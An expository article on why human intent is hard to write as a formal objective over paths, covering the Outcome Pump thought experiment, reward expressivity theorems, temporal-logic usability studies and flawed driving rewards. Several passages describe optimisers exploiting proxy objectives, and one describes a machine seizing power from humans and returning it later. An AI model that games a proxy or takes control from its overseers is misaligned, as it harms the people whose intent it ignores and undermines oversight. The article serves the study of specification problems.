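# The unsolved problem of reducing human intent to a formal metric over real-world paths

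## What it means to score a path

Anything that plans has to favor some courses of action over others. A route-finding program selects short routes, and a person carrying soup across a room tries to walk without spilling it. A *path objective* makes such a preference explicit by giving every possible course of events a number, so that a planner can rank them and take the best. Engineers routinely write such rules for narrow jobs, but nobody knows how to write one for the open world that captures a person's *intent*, meaning what the person wants done and the unstated conditions they would insist on. The problem comes up in robotics, economics, movement science and AI safety. It concerns people as well as machines, since people often cannot say what makes one way of doing something better than another.

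### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave the problem its best-known illustration in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines the Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine. Its user assigns each outcome a probability that time will reset. If the user sets this to 99% for heads and 1% for tails, then tosses a fair coin, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The device has scanners, some pattern matching, and whatever scoring rule the user enters, but it has no mind and can't take instructions in English.

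Suppose a man in a wheelchair uses the device to try to get his elderly mother out of a burning building. He holds up her photograph so that the scanners can identify her body, and he makes a reset less likely the further her body gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body away from the centre at great speed, which scores very highly under his rule. Distance was a *proxy*, a path objective that stands in for the intended one because somebody can write it down.

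The device has an Emergency Regret Button, which puts a huge penalty on any future in which the user presses it. The penalty depends on the press and not on his horror at the result, so the button doesn't cover every condition he forgot to state. In the story, a burning beam kills him before he reaches it. If he had also penalised futures that scatter the building's materials over a large volume, he would have ruled out an explosion, but his mother could still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. A longer wish might also exclude futures in which the walls crumble, so that there is no "inside" to leave, or in which a worker carries out her body after the fire. Requiring that she live is closer to what he wants but still allows burns. Requiring that she also be healthy leaves out her state of mind. Yudkowsky imagines a purple monster that seizes her and carries her off, alive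 and traumatised. The user must also decide how to weigh her survival against other losses. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though he would rather not. It is less clear whether he would accept the death of a convicted murderer, or of two.

On Yudkowsky's account, the man rejects blowing up the building because he pictures the explosion and foresees his mother's death, not because he has stored a statement that it is a bad idea. When he writes the rejection into the rule, he records one verdict but leaves out the judgement that produced it. If he carries on, he ends up with what Yudkowsky calls a "giant lookup table" of verdicts on every path through time. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", which he considers finite but not small. In a May 2024 note, he added that he was arguing about how complex human values are,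 not that a machine could not understand or predict them. A planner might predict that the man would hate the explosion and still choose it, if its objective includes only distance.

Some readers have replied that the device would not behave like this. The Pump does not hunt for the highest score. It re-weights things that could have happened anyway. If $P_0(\tau)$ is the ordinary probability of a course of events $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ is its chance of a reset, then

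$$P(\tau) \propto P_0(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - r(\tau)\bigr).$$

If, to use invented numbers, firefighters had a one in ten chance of getting the mother out and an explosion had a one in a million chance of throwing her out, the rescue would still be about a thousand times as likely under a rule that favoured the explosion 99 to 1. The deadline also matters, because there is hardly any ordinary way to get her a hundred metres away within five seconds, but there are plenty within twenty minutes. Each extra condition (alive, unhurt, moving slowly) makes an ordinary rescue more likely relative to the explosion, so adding conditions can help even if the list is incomplete.

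The reply works for a mild rule, but Yudkowsky's puts no ceiling on distance, and he presents such rules as a way to get the highest possible score. A steep enough rule outweighs any difference in ordinary likelihood. Likelihood here also means likelihood under physics, which may not match a bystander's idea of what is likely. The most likely way to satisfy the sensors could be a sensor fault. Where the reply does work, it works because the firefighters already share the man's views about windows, burns and terror, and act on them without instruction. His rule can be short because other people's judgement has shaped the events it selects among.

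### Paths, policies and scores

Most of the vocabulary for scoring paths comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its actions. A *path*, or trajectory, is a complete sequence of states and actions over time, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_T)$. It can be as small as reaching for a cup or as large as a stretch of world history. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions that gives every action a probability in each state. The same policy usually produces different paths on different occasions, because both the world and the choice of action involve chance. A *reward*, $R$, is a number for a single step, and a *cost* is a reward with its sign reversed.

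Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out how the pieces fit together. The score of a path is $G(\tau)$. In reinforcement learning, leaving aside any discount for later steps, it is the sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G(\tau) = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_{T-1},$$

where $R_t$ is the reward for the step that begins in state $s_t$ with action $a_t$ and leads to the next state.

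The score of a policy is the average score of the paths it produces, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)].$$

The path objective $G$ is called return in reinforcement learning, utility in decision theory, and cost (with a minus sign) in control theory. Knox and colleagues treat designing any of these as the same problem. We cannot observe $J$ directly, but we can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging $G$ over the resulting paths. Any errors in $G$ carry over to the optimised policy, however good the optimiser is.

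Because $J$ is an average, it depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Suppose the man can choose between two plans. The stairwell gets his mother out nine times in ten, for a score of 10, and otherwise fails, for a score of 0. The ladder always works but takes longer, and scores 8. The stairwell has the higher average, 9 to 8. If failure scores −20 instead, the three outcomes keep the same order, but the stairwell's average drops to 7, below the ladder's 8. So wherever chance is involved, a person who supplies an objective has to say how much worse one path is than another, which is much harder than ranking them.

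Engineers call $G$ and $J$ "performance metrics", meaning scores. Mathematicians use "metric" to mean a distance function, which takes two points and is never negative, is zero only when the points coincide, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the length of a detour through a third point. A path objective takes one path at a time, can be negative, and need not satisfy any of these conditions. In the Pump example, the distance between the mother and the centre of the building is a metric in the mathematician's sense, and the man turned it into an objective by deciding that a greater distance was better. One can also build an objective from a distance between paths, by scoring each path on how close it lies to an ideal one. Somebody then has to express the intent by specifying the ideal path.

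### End states and whole paths

It would be simpler to ignore the path and score only where it ends. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains what this would lose in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). A planner with preferences over future states chooses between two courses of action by looking at the world after the action is over, or long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens on the way. (Byrnes first called these "preferences over trajectories" and changed the wording when readers misunderstood him.)

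His example, borrowed from an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, is a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap the pineapple for mushroom, another to go back to pineapple, and so on in a circle. If the customer cares about which pizza they end up with, the swaps waste money. But if the customer doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run, the swaps are cheap entertainment, and no ranking of final pizzas could express what the customer wants.

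The gap matters when the planner is powerful. "The humans will remain in control" is a condition on every moment of a path, whereas "The humans will ultimately wind up in control" allows a machine to take power from people today and return it much later. In later comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes counts even a concern for the universe in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD as a preference about future states, because events during the course of action play no real part in it. He also admits that nobody knows how to formalise the alternative. People easily recognise "going to the football game", which combines things to do now, things to do later and expectations about how it will all turn out, but they cannot write it as mathematics.

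The line between states and paths is less firm than these examples suggest, because states contain records. Two rescues might leave the mother equally healthy on Friday even though one kept her in the smoke for an hour, but if she remembers that hour, the memory is part of Friday's state. In the extreme case, a logbook could record every event as it happens, and any preference about the path would become a preference about the book's final contents. If the planner can tamper with the book, it can score well by forging entries. If nobody can tamper with it, scoring the final contents is equivalent to scoring the path. The line also blurs where the laws of motion are reversible, because an exact final state then determines the whole history that led to it, and any ranking of histories corresponds to some ranking of final states. But no one could write that ranking down, since a preference for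 telling the truth right now would become a condition on the arrangement of atoms decades later. Anyone who has to write the objective therefore has good reason to score paths.

### Some objective always fits

Scoring whole histories has a drawback of its own: it is too permissive. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, makes the point with a short construction in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy at all, and let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ an action. Define

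$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy would take action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a function awards 1 for each step that follows a given policy and 0 for any other step. Over a hundred steps the policy scores 100, and any policy that departs from it even once scores less, so the original policy is optimal, whatever it was. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. The creature maximises a function that awards 1 for exactly those twitches, each in its exact historical setting. A more ordinary example is a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home, who has not been cheated because the purpose of the trip was to spend a few days in Paris.

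Shah was arguing against people who infer from an AI system's coherence that it must pursue goals. For anyone trying to score paths, his argument means that some objective always fits a given body of behaviour, so finding one is no achievement. Like Yudkowsky's lookup table, $U$ is also useless in advance, because one has to know the whole policy before writing it.

A useful objective differs from $U$ in how it handles new cases. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an earlier essay in the same series, Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up a stored move for every position. They play identically until the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses. Then the first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to any half-competent opponent. "It is trying to win" is a good description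 of the first program because it predicts what the program does under new rules. The man with the Outcome Pump likewise needs a rule that ranks the explosion correctly, even though he never thought of an explosion. Countless functions match his judgment on the rescues he did think of, and it is hard to see how to pick out the one that matches it on the rest without already knowing what he meant.

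Grace's partial answer is that behaviour is not the only evidence. She describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off sooner or later. Similarly, a creature's actual preferences may conflict with the tidy function that an observer fits to its movements. Grace also thinks that creatures that resolve conflicts among their preferences will rarely end up valuing a particular series of twitches. If she is right, some candidates deserve far more credence than others. But she grants that it is not obvious in what sense anything inside a creature corresponds to a preference, and Shah holds that many people pursue goals although "there is no goal baked into the brain".

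### Specification and self-knowledge

Scoring a path raises two problems. *Specification* is the task of writing a function that ranks paths as a person would, including paths the person has never imagined. *Self-knowledge* is the question of whether the person has such a ranking. Readers debated the second problem in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, after one of them proposed wishing that the genie interpret every wish as the wisher would. Others replied that much of this interpretation may not exist until somebody asks about a particular case, and that the answers may depend on the order of the questions or on what the wisher has recently learned. One commenter thought these gaps were mostly harmless. A person may have no settled preference between a life of 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and one of 201 years with a 21% chance, and so will not much mind which one the genie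 picks. The same person would mind very much being turned into a fungal colony, but that preference is easy to guess.

This is fair for close calls. It is less reassuring when someone's strong feeling changes with the wording of the question. It also offers little help with ordinary movement. People reach for a cup by much the same route each time without knowing what makes that route the best, or whether it is the best by any measure.

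*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which movement scientists call inverse optimal control, addresses both problems by estimating a reward from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high $J$ under a given reward. The inverse problem starts with recorded paths from an expert, $\mathcal{D} = \{\tau_i\}$, and looks for a reward that best explains them, which a machine can then train on. Most methods alternate between two steps, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes. Typically, one step finds the behaviour that the current reward favours, and the other adjusts the reward to bring that behaviour closer to the expert's. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to a paper by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*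 (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward with which an artificial agent could do its job. The first aim concerns self-knowledge and the second concerns specification. They also argued that a reward is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. The method lets people show what they want instead of writing it down, although many different rewards fit the same demonstrations equally well.

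## Which objectives a formal language can express

Inverse reinforcement learning can recover only the goals that a reward function can express, and some ordinary instructions can't be expressed that way. People who write objectives by hand face the same limit. Computer scientists have several formal languages for objectives, but each has some objectives it can't express.

### One errand in four languages

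Suppose someone tells a delivery robot to go home quickly and stay off the main road. The standard formal language for this is *Markov reward*, which gives each step a number that depends only on the state it starts in, the action, and the state it leads to. The robot might lose 1 point for every minute of the trip and another 100 for every minute on the main road. This rule is easy to write, but it doesn't ban the main road, because the robot will spend a minute there whenever that shortens the trip by more than 100 minutes.

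Now suppose the robot should also collect a parcel on the way. If the state records only the robot's position, arriving home earns the same reward with or without the parcel. A *reward machine* fixes this by adding a small memory, made up of a finite set of modes, rules for switching between them, and rewards that can depend on the switch. The machine starts in the mode "no parcel", switches to "carrying" when the robot reaches the depot, and then to "delivered" when the robot gets home. Only the second switch earns the 500 points, so arriving home without the parcel earns nothing.

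*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which engineers have long used to check computer systems, does away with points. A formula in LTL is true or false of a whole path. Its main operators are **G** (always), **F** (at some point), **X** (at the next step) and **U** (until). The errand becomes

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{parcel} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{home}) \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{road}.$$

The formula is true if the robot has the parcel at some point, is home then or later, and is never on the main road. A policy's score is the probability that its path makes the formula true. Saving time can no longer make up for a minute on the main road, but the formula omits "quickly". *Signal temporal logic* (STL), a variant for measured quantities, adds deadlines and thresholds. In STL, $\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\text{home}$ means "home within 30 minutes", but getting home in 10 minutes still counts the same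 as getting home in 29.

The freest of the four languages allows any function on whole paths. If $m(\tau)$ is the length of the trip in minutes, the errand could be

$$G(\tau) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1+m(\tau)} & \text{if the robot collects the parcel, gets home and avoids the road,}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This covers the parcel, the speed and the ban together. But the robot gets no feedback until the trip is over, and the language doesn't help its user find the right function. The man with the Outcome Pump could have entered any function he liked, but he didn't know which one to enter.

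### Two stretches of road

It takes only two steps to defeat a plain sum of rewards. Imagine a driver who must keep to one side of the road over two stretches. Left then left is fine, and so is right then right, but either mixture is bad. Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for keeping left and right on the first stretch, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ the rewards on the second. Whatever the numbers,

$$(l_1 + l_2) + (r_1 + r_2) = (l_1 + r_2) + (r_1 + l_2).$$

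The two good paths are on the left-hand side of the equation and the two bad ones are on the right. If both good paths scored higher than both bad paths, the left-hand side would be larger, but the two sides are equal. Raising the rewards for keeping left, for example, raises the score of left-left but also lifts both mixed paths above right-right. Discounting the second stretch only rescales $l_2$ and $r_2$, so the same equation holds.

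The designer can fix this by recording in the state which side the driver used on the first stretch. On the second stretch, the driver then gets 1 point for matching that side and 0 for switching, so both good paths score 1 and both bad ones score 0.

Remembering the past makes the state larger. Remembering one side only doubles the number of situations on the second stretch. But a designer who doesn't know what will matter, and so keeps the entire record, has $2^{20}$ possible histories after 20 stretches, just over a million, and a learner has to discover what to do in each of them. To keep the memory small, somebody must already know which parts of the past the instruction depends on. Choosing what to remember therefore specifies part of the intent before anyone sets a reward.

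### When a sum of rewards is enough

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of failure in general. They imagined a designer who knows what she wants and has to convey it to a learning agent through reward alone. She may define her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of paths. They proved that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

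Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure for telling whether a reward exists for a given set of acceptable policies. It lists the neighbouring policies, which differ from an acceptable one by one action, and works out how often each policy is expected to visit each state. It then searches for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same score and every neighbour a lower one, and reports failure if there is none. They ran it on random tasks in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible, and the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

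In another experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a fire, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. The obvious reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Agents trained on it came close to the behavior the designers wanted but never matched it exactly. The designers accepted two policies, both extremely cautious. Next to the fire, these policies chose a move that could not land the agent in it and relied on a slip to make progress. Agents trained on a reward from the procedure learned this behavior quickly.

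But the procedure started from a set of acceptable policies. Four states and three actions allow only 81 fixed policies, so a person could conceivably review them all. Nobody can do that for a household robot, and a designer who could would have already decided what the robot should do before writing a reward. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and yet have no single reward that works in all of them. The designer therefore needs to know which environment the agent will be in, which she doesn't know in the open world.

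Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, hypothesised that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that this is true of a person's preferences exactly when those preferences obey five axioms. Their result allows the discount on later rewards to vary from step to step, and the proof has a computer-checked version.

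Four of the axioms are the classic ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: if someone prefers an apple to a banana, they also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

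These four guarantee a utility $u$ for every history, such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher average. The remaining axiom concerns time. If the same step $t$ comes before two histories $A$ and $B$, the difference between them may shrink but may not change direction:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

The driver breaks this rule. Under it, preferring left on the second stretch after keeping left would mean that left is better whatever came before, while preferring right after keeping right would mean the opposite. Someone who accepts only the four classic axioms can still have a reward, by setting the reward at each step to the change in $u$. But that reward depends on the whole history, and Bowling and colleagues point out that it may be impossible for any agent with limited memory to compute.

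Some demands that look reasonable also break the classic axioms. Suppose a courier firm wants the fastest service that breaks at most one item per run on average. It has three routes: a 40-minute route that breaks two items, a 60-minute route that breaks one, and an 80-minute route that breaks none. Between the first two, the firm prefers the 60-minute route, because the 40-minute route exceeds the limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin each day to choose between the 80-minute route and one of the others. Mixing in the 60-minute route averages 70 minutes and half a breakage per run, while mixing in the 40-minute route averages 60 minutes and one breakage. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the firm prefers the mixture with the 40-minute route. Adding the same alternative to both options has reversed its preference. A firm whose insurance covers one breakage per run might see nothing wrong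 with this, but the independence axiom forbids it. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with limits of this kind can fall outside their definition of a goal.

Completeness is the axiom that bears most directly on self-knowledge. Being indifferent between two paths is different from having no view about them, and Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether anyone can compare values such as justice and mercy. Their theorem shows that a reward exists for a person with complete and consistent preferences, but it doesn't help people find out whether they have such preferences.

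### Seventeen languages compared

If a sum of rewards is too narrow, the natural response is to use a richer language. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 languages for specifying objectives. They say one language can express another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

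Linear temporal logic (LTL) and discounted rewards each fail to express some objectives. LTL can't rank three routes home that take 10, 12 and 15 minutes, because a formula gives each route either a 1 or a 0, so at least two must tie. Discounted rewards, with or without a reward machine, can't fully capture "never". Suppose a robot has a one in a million chance of straying onto the main road each minute. If it runs for ever, it is certain to stray eventually, so the formula "never on the road" gives it a score of 0, while a robot that never strays scores 1. Discounted rewards can't reproduce that jump, because a tiny change in the policy can only produce a tiny change in the score.

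Even arbitrary functions on whole paths cannot express every objective. Suppose a passenger wants a bus that is on time at least half the time and doesn't care about anything beyond that. A function that scores a punctual trip above a late one gives a higher average score to a bus that is punctual nine times in ten than to one that is punctual six times in ten, though the passenger is indifferent between them. The passenger's requirement applies to the policy rather than to any one path, so averaging path scores cannot capture it. *Modal* tasks, which concern what remains possible, raise a similar difficulty. An example is never going anywhere one could not come back from. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines when Markov reward can express modal tasks, tasks with several objectives, and tasks that involve an aversion to risk.

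Even freely choosing a score for every policy cannot express every objective. Some people want safety to come strictly first, with speed only breaking ties. When policies can vary continuously, a single number per policy cannot represent some rankings of this kind. Of the languages compared, only one can express every objective, and it requires users to rank all the policies themselves.

One of the equivalences that Subramani and colleagues proved also relies on a lookup table like Yudkowsky's. Any function on whole paths can be rewritten as a Markov reward with a further function applied to the total. They choose rewards so that no two paths have the same total, and the further function then maps each total to the desired score for its path. They acknowledge that results which depend on such arbitrary functions may have less practical importance.

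"On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning" concludes that no language is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. It proves its claims about expressiveness, but it does not study optimisation, so its suggestion that the most expressive languages may be intractable in general is a judgement. The results cover only policies that act on the current state, and some may change for agents with memory.

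### Learning what to remember

Engineers usually train a robot on an LTL formula by converting the formula into an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of modes that tracks how much of the formula the robot has satisfied so far. The robot then chooses its actions based on both its surroundings and the current mode, which serves as memory, like the driver's remembered side. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* that, in the worst case, the number of modes grows as an exponential of an exponential in the number of basic conditions. At a rate of $2^{2^n}$, three conditions would require 256 modes and five would require more than four billion. Some everyday instructions, such as "Put back as many chairs as you took out", have no finite automaton because they require a count with no upper limit.

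Brozovich and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict, from the path so far, whether the robot will go on to satisfy the specification. Predicting this well requires keeping track of progress, so the network's internal features can stand in for the automaton's mode. A second network chooses actions from those features and the current state. They proved that actions can be chosen as well from the features as from the mode if the predictions are accurate enough and different modes always lead to clearly different chances of success. In experiments on grid worlds and simulated robots, the method did better than methods built on automata, and it also learned a counting task that no finite automaton can represent.

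This removes much of the burden of memory and weakens the case for using only step-by-step rewards. But somebody still has to write the objective, because the predictor trains on labels that mark each finished path as a success or a failure, and those labels come from an existing specification.

### Can people read a specification?

Supporters of temporal logic often argue that it is readable enough for a person to check whether a formula matches what they meant. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers from the preceding decade that made such claims and found that none had tested its formulas on anyone but its own authors. They therefore ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

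Each participant judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a map and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win (making it "valid"), whether some such plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They saw the specification as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect to get about 50% right.

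People usually recognised a valid specification but usually missed one that allowed the blue team to lose, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allowed. Participants preferred the English text, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher and were very confident, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

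*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge specifications more accurately when they have to draw example paths. Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that a specification allowed before calling it valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. One of these groups also had software that rejected any path outside the specification. There were now only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Of the 55 people who completed the experiment, the analysis excluded four who had been asked to think aloud and eight who gave up on the task. The rest averaged 65%, with scores of 62% in the group that drew nothing, 66% in the group that drew paths without feedback and 67% in the group with feedback. The differences were not significant, and drawing the paths roughly doubled the time people spent.

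The game had a short, exact definition of winning, so the participants knew what the intent was and only had to check whether a formula matched it. Hurley and colleagues expect people to do worse on harder tasks, and describe the job as a search for cases that meet the requirements but violate the intent. One participant did this by imagining that the robot was suicidal and trying to get caught. This is a good way to read any objective before giving it to an optimiser. Neither experiment shows how well trained auditors could do with a system they know well, and both teams suggest that people whose job is to find loopholes might do better.

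Writing formulas is harder than reading them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave short exercises to two groups of students in a logic course and to researchers who had used LTL. The student groups got 23% and 24% of translations from formulas into English wrong, and the researchers 15%. For translations from English into formulas, the error rates rose to 47% for both student groups and 28% for the researchers. The most common mistake was to leave out an "always". The correct formula for "once the alarm has sounded, the door stays open" is $\mathbf{G}(\text{alarm} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\text{open})$. Without the inner **G**, the door may close as soon as the alarm stops.

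Some of these mistakes come from English rather than logic. Several students read "Blue will turn on" as implying that the blue light is off now, which is sensible but not the intended reading. Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, reanalysed one set of LTL errors and found that confusion over whether to write down such unstated meanings could explain nearly half of the novices' mistakes and 80% of the experts'. Experts seem to mostly know what the symbols mean but misjudge how much of what a speaker left unsaid belongs in the formula, so the problem of capturing intent arises even in a single sentence.

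Examples can help people express their intent as a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how a team with a background in logic translated dangerous driving scenarios into STL. They used a program that generates behaviour satisfying a draft formula, so that the writer can see where the formula differs from the intent and revise it. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example paths as acceptable or not instead of writing a formula and, where possible, answers questions in plain language. The program can start with millions of candidate formulas and discards every one that disagrees with the user's responses. The method assumes that the user knows the intended behaviour and can recognise it in an example.

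### Proof against a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes basing the safety of advanced AI on specifications of this kind. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

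Proofs are attractive because they cover every path the model allows, including those nobody thought of, whereas tests sample only some of the paths a system might take. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, so people could use a plan from a system they do not trust if it came with a proof they could check. The specification only has to rule out harm, not rank all the acceptable outcomes, so writing it is a smaller task than writing down everything a person wants.

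The objection is that the proof is only as good as the model and the specification. If the model leaves out the gas main, a verifier can certify a rescue plan that sets it off. If the specification requires only that the mother end up far from the building, the verifier can certify the same plan even with a perfect model. Somebody has to notice the omission, but the people Siu and colleagues tested usually failed to notice when a specification allowed a loss, even though they knew exactly what winning meant. As of 2026, nobody has written a specification of harm for the open world. The approach is more promising in enclosed settings, where engineers can model the surroundings closely and agree in advance on what must not happen.

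## Writing the objective by hand: the case of driving

Driving should be one of the easier activities to write an objective for. The traffic code already specifies much of what a driver must do, nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and companies have recorded millions of miles of driving to test a score against. Yet researchers have published driving objectives that rate a crash above staying parked, and a score still in use in 2026 gives no weight to which way the car is going.

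### Listing, measuring and weighing

The designer first has to list what makes a drive good. Knox and colleagues name progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on people outside the car. The designer must then measure each of these, combine the measurements into one number, and decide whose interests it should reflect. Passengers, taxi firms, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the road all have a stake. How much each should count may differ between cities and vehicles, so a single car could need several objectives. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether an objective serves these stakeholders well.

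Even progress is hard to measure. If each stretch of road is scored by the fraction of the route it covers, so that a complete trip scores 1, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would prefer the taxi that cancels. The value of a partial trip depends on the passenger's plans. Getting out a kilometre short of a pharmacy is a nuisance for someone who wants a snack and could be serious for someone who urgently needs medicine, and the car usually has no information about the purpose of the trip.

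A designer could measure lawbreaking by the penalties it attracts, but these take different forms, such as fines, lost hours and time in prison, and they leave out the costs to everyone else. Passengers' experience includes the fright of late braking, even if the car was never in danger. A survey after every ride would be tiresome and its answers biased, so the designer might instead record whether passengers book the service again. Each of these measures replaces part of what the designer meant by a good drive with something a computer can record.

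A designer can combine the measurements by converting them all to money. Government agencies already do this for deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. The designer then needs no separate weights, but somebody still has to set the prices. If the prices are based on what people will pay, ten minutes of a rich passenger's time counts for more than ten minutes of a poor pedestrian's, unless the designer corrects for income.

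### A crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and studied 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 described its learning problem in full, so they wrote to the authors for the missing details. Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presumed that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. The test could be applied to 9 of the 10 reward functions, and 7 of those 9 gave the crash the higher score.

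In the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator, a car earned 1 point for each metre of progress. It lost at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, but 2 points, or 100,000 times as much, for moving fully onto the pavement. On a 1 km route, a car that crashed halfway would have about 500 points, while a parked car would have 0. The main deterrent was that a crash ended the run, so the car could earn no more points. In Min, Kim and Huh's 2019 reward for highway driving, a car lost 10 points for a crash and earned half a point for overtaking another car, so overtaking twenty cars offset a crash.

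Few passengers want to overtake for its own sake. The half point is a hint about how to drive, and 13 of the 19 papers used such hints, a practice called *reward shaping*. Some designers rewarded a car for keeping to the centre of its lane, others for steering straight or not changing lanes. Hints speed up learning, because without them a program may get little useful feedback until the trip is over. But a hint can be wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from someone stumbling along the kerb. Jaritz and colleagues, who trained a car for a racing game, reported that it did not take the best line, partly because their reward kept it in the middle of the track.

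Designers can give hints without changing which policies are best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described one way to do this, which is to reward the car for each step towards a goal and subtract the same amount for each step back, so that the hints cancel out. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the papers that used shaping. None described a safeguard like this or separated the hints from the outcomes the designers cared about.

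### How much risk a score accepts

Ranking the parked car above the crash does not settle how dangerous a car may be. Suppose that arriving scores +100, staying parked 0 and crashing halfway −100, and that the trip is 10 km long. If the car arrives with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

$$0 = 100p - 100(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 0.5$, or one successful trip for every crash. The car covers 10 km on the successful trip and 5 km before the crash. Under this objective, then, driving beats staying parked as long as the car averages more than 15 km between collisions.

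Knox and colleagues call this balance an *indifference point*. For trips of length $L$, the distance per collision at the indifference point is

$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L.$$

If a crash costs $C$ points instead of 100, then $p/(1-p) = C/100$, and so

$$C = 100\left(\frac{D}{L} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

To tolerate only one collision per million kilometres on 10 km trips, the designer needs a penalty of 9,999,950, or about 10 million. As with the stairwell and the ladder, ranking the paths is not enough, and the designer also has to supply a judgement about acceptable risk. The right penalty also depends on details that seem unrelated to safety, such as trip length. If trips are 1 km long and each arrival still earns 100, the same standard requires a penalty of about 100 million. With a single penalty for all collisions, a scraped bumper also counts the same as a cyclist's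 death.

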